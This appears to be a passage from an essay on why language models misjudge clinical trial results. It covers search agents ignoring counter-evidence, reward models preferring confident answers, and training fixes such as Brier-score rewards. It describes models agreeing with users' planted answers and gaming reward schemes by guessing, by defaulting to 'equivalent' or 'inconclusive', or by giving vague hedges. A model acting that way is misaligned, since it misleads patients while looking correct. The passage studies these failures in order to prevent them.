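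*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that planting a wrong answer before the search lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, mostly because the models gave wrong answers, not because they became more cautious. With a planted answer, pages with counter-evidence appeared in one Qwen model's search results 9.5 points less often, but the model opened such pages 32.5 points less often, so it was passing over evidence that the search had found.

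The cause is less clear for another model, which repeated the planted answer in its queries and got back more pages supporting it. The search engine matched words, so the researchers could not tell whether the model favored supporting evidence or the wording of its queries produced those results. The model may also have followed a user's hint because it treated the user as reliable or because it tended to agree with users. Getting models to open more pages with opposing evidence did not always make their answers more accurate, so finding the right trials does not fully solve the problem.

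*Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies a related habit using tasks in which a model must discover a hidden rule by choosing what to test. In the classic human version, participants learn that 2-4-6 fits the rule. Those who suspect the rule is "numbers rising by two" tend to test 8-10-12, which fits their guess, instead of 1-2-3, which could refute it.

One-sided answers are common in commercial research tools. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested such tools with leading questions on debated topics and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. The rate was 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% for Copilot's. The questions were not about treatments, and a one-sided answer is sometimes right. But a patient who asks one of these tools why a new drug is better could get a well-referenced list of reasons from trials that together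 show equivalence.

### Raters who prefer decisive answers

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

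A slight preference among raters can greatly change a model's behaviour. Suppose raters see two answers about equivalent drugs, one naming a winner and one saying that the drugs work equally well. They choose the more decisive-sounding answer, the one naming a winner, 60% of the time. The usual reward model treats the odds of choosing one answer over another as e raised to the difference in their rewards. The odds here are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

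Let q be the share of answers naming a winner before training, p the share afterwards, g the reward gap and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the p that maximises

p × g − β × [p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the KL divergence. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

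p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × e^(g/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of naming a winner rise by a factor of e^4.05, or about 58. For a model that named one 20% of the time, the odds rise from 0.25 to 14.4, so it names one about 94% of the time. The table shows the result for other values, starting from the same 20%.

| Raters who choose the winner | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
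| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. It assumes that training runs until the reward cannot improve, that only two answers are possible and that nothing else in training rewards accuracy.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence scores at random to identical answers. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high confidence scores, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

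The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

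These experiments do not establish that raters' preferences cause the tendency. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, but it does not measure whether they do. Alternatively, hedged answers in the training data may have been wrong more often, and the reward models may have learned to treat hedging as a sign of error.

A preference for confidence is also different from a preference for naming a winner, since "Both drugs work equally well" is as direct as "the new drug works better". The measured bias can therefore explain why models seldom answered "uncertain effect" on MedEvidence, and it could lead a model to falsely report either a difference or equivalence after an inconclusive trial. It does not explain why a model would name a winner after a trial that clearly showed equivalence. Raters would have to find a winner more helpful than a tie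 for that to happen, which is the conjecture in the worked example.

### Training on paired abstracts

The most direct remedy for spin is to train a model to reach the same verdict on a trial whether or not the abstract contains spin. Yun and colleagues tested models on the 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 trial, but those pairs would be poor training material as they stand. The two versions can contain different results, and a neutral conclusion can still overstate a null result, so a model trained to copy such conclusions would learn to claim equivalence that the evidence doesn't show. Pairs like those proposed for the test would be better, because both versions have the same numbers and the verdict is computed.

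The training set also needs trials in which the new treatment really was better, some of them with enthusiastic wording. Otherwise the model could learn to deny a benefit whenever it meets promotional language. Leng and colleagues used this kind of balance to reduce overconfidence. They trained reward models to prefer high confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one, so that neither level of confidence was always preferred. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 6.44 points on a set of maths problems, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

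General medical training is no substitute, since medically fine-tuned models did no better than ordinary ones at detecting spin or matching Cochrane reviews. Even a little fine-tuning can make a model worse at other subjects. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty in maths before its main training. It became the best calibrated of their maths models, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly.

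### Rewarding the computed verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a program instead of a human rater, as it often does in maths and coding. For trial reports, a program could compute the verdict from the confidence interval and the equivalence margin, then reward answers that match it, regardless of how confident they sound.

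Training labels have to distinguish equivalence from a lack of evidence. The contest data from Wang and colleagues include 7,292 trials for training, but their answer "not different" covers every nonsignificant result. Rewarding that answer would teach models to call treatments equal when a trial was inconclusive.

*VeriLogic* (2026) handles a similar problem in logic puzzles, where a statement can be true, false or unknown. A model that cannot prove the statement either way gets credit for answering "unknown" only if that is the correct label. The same rule would suit trials, where a model should be rewarded for answering "inconclusive" only when the interval supports it.

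A computed reward also has a narrow scope. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that choosing the right medicine may depend on first checking the patient's kidneys, allergies and other drugs. A model could learn to classify every trial correctly and still recommend a drug that is dangerous for the patient who asked.

Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer and a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on general-knowledge questions, its calibration error on other subjects rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

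### Scoring probabilities instead of verdicts

In their alternative, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The squared part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model's average reward for a given answer is highest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. That average is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

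Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Under that rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, when the model states that probability, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty has a limit.

On the general-knowledge questions, calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with the reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On maths, the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26.

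Igoe and colleagues used Brier rewards to train Qwen3 to state the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. The trained versions beat a constant answer of 50% in all three fields, which the untrained frontier models had not done overall. The researchers also trained a related version on two fields and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, perhaps because half the hypotheses in every field were true, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Training on cell biology is therefore unlikely to teach a model to interpret clinical trials.

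For trials, the most useful probabilities would be about the true difference. With a flat prior and a margin of 5 points, the results of trials A and B imply the following:

| Trial | New drug better by more than 5 | Within 5 points | Old drug better by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: +1 (−2 to +4) | 0.4% | 99.5% | Under 0.1% |
| B: +3 (−6 to +12) | 33% | 63% | 4% |

In both trials, the difference most likely falls within the margin, so a model rewarded only for picking the most likely case would call both equivalent. Scoring the model's probabilities penalises it for treating equivalence as certain. The Brier score for three outcomes is the sum of the squared errors, and lower is better. After trial B, a model that gives the probabilities in the table has an expected score of 0.49, compared with 0.74 for one that gives equivalence a probability of 1.

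This kind of training requires the true difference, or a close estimate of it. A developer could show the model a small trial and score its probabilities against the results of a large later trial of the same drugs, much as Igoe and colleagues used an unseen experiment. The later trials should come from a registry as well as from journals, because null results missing from the journals would bias the answers used for training.

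### Showing raters the interval

Human raters will still judge qualities that a program cannot, such as clarity and tact. But a rater who sees only two answers about antidepressants cannot tell which one matches the trial. Showing raters the trial's confidence interval and equivalence margin would let them choose the answer that matches it.

Training could push the model towards the faithful answer even if only some raters checked the interval. Suppose a share s of raters check it and always choose the faithful answer, while the rest still choose the unsupported winner 60% of the time. Raters then choose the unsupported winner in 0.6 × (1 − s) of comparisons, which is less than half once s exceeds one sixth.

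Showing raters only the numbers may not be enough. The clinicians in the 2014 trial saw the results and still rated treatments more highly when the abstract had spin. Academics in McShane and Gal's studies changed their answers when the p-value crossed 0.05, and raters with the same habit would reward a model for answering "no difference" about trial B. Raters should therefore also see the computed verdict, with a sentence explaining what the interval does and does not rule out.

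Some developers combine several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. This would do little to correct a bias the models share, and all five that Fein and colleagues tested scored the direct wrong answer higher.

### When "no difference" becomes the safe answer

A developer worried about false differences might penalise them heavily. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a false difference loses 8 points, and any other wrong verdict earns nothing. After reading a trial, a model gives an 85% probability that it shows the new drug is better and a 15% probability that it shows equivalence. The first row of the table gives the average reward for each answer, and the other rows extend the 8-point penalty to more errors.

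| Errors that cost 8 points | "Better" | "Equivalent" | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False differences | −0.35 | **+0.15** | 0 |
| False differences and false equivalences | −0.35 | −6.65 | **0** |
| All wrong verdicts | **−0.35** | −6.65 | −8 |

If only false differences are penalised, the model scores best by answering "equivalent", although it gives that answer an 85% chance of being wrong. Adding a penalty for false equivalence makes "inconclusive" the best answer, even though the model gives that verdict no chance of being right. The most likely verdict is the best answer only when every wrong verdict carries the same penalty. A developer may want to penalise more harmful errors more heavily, but should first work out how likely a real difference would then have to be for the model to score best by reporting one.

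Training against a bias in only one direction has overshot before. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers selected training data to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise length, even scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

An unbalanced mix of training examples can have the same effect as penalizing some errors more than others, because a model that ignores the interval earns the most reward by always giving the most common verdict. The safeguards proposed for the test also apply to training: a balanced mix of verdicts, reports that differ only in their intervals, and a separate count of each kind of error on trials the model has not seen.

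When a model answers in free text, it can avoid every penalty with a sentence such as "Both drugs can help, and more research is needed." That sentence is true after trials A, B and C, so a patient learns nothing from it about any of them. The reward should therefore depend on whether the answer gives the size of the difference and what the trial ruled out. After trial B, for example, a model could earn the reward by writing that slightly more people improved on the new drug, but that the old one could still be better by up to 6 in 100 or worse by up to 12 in 100.
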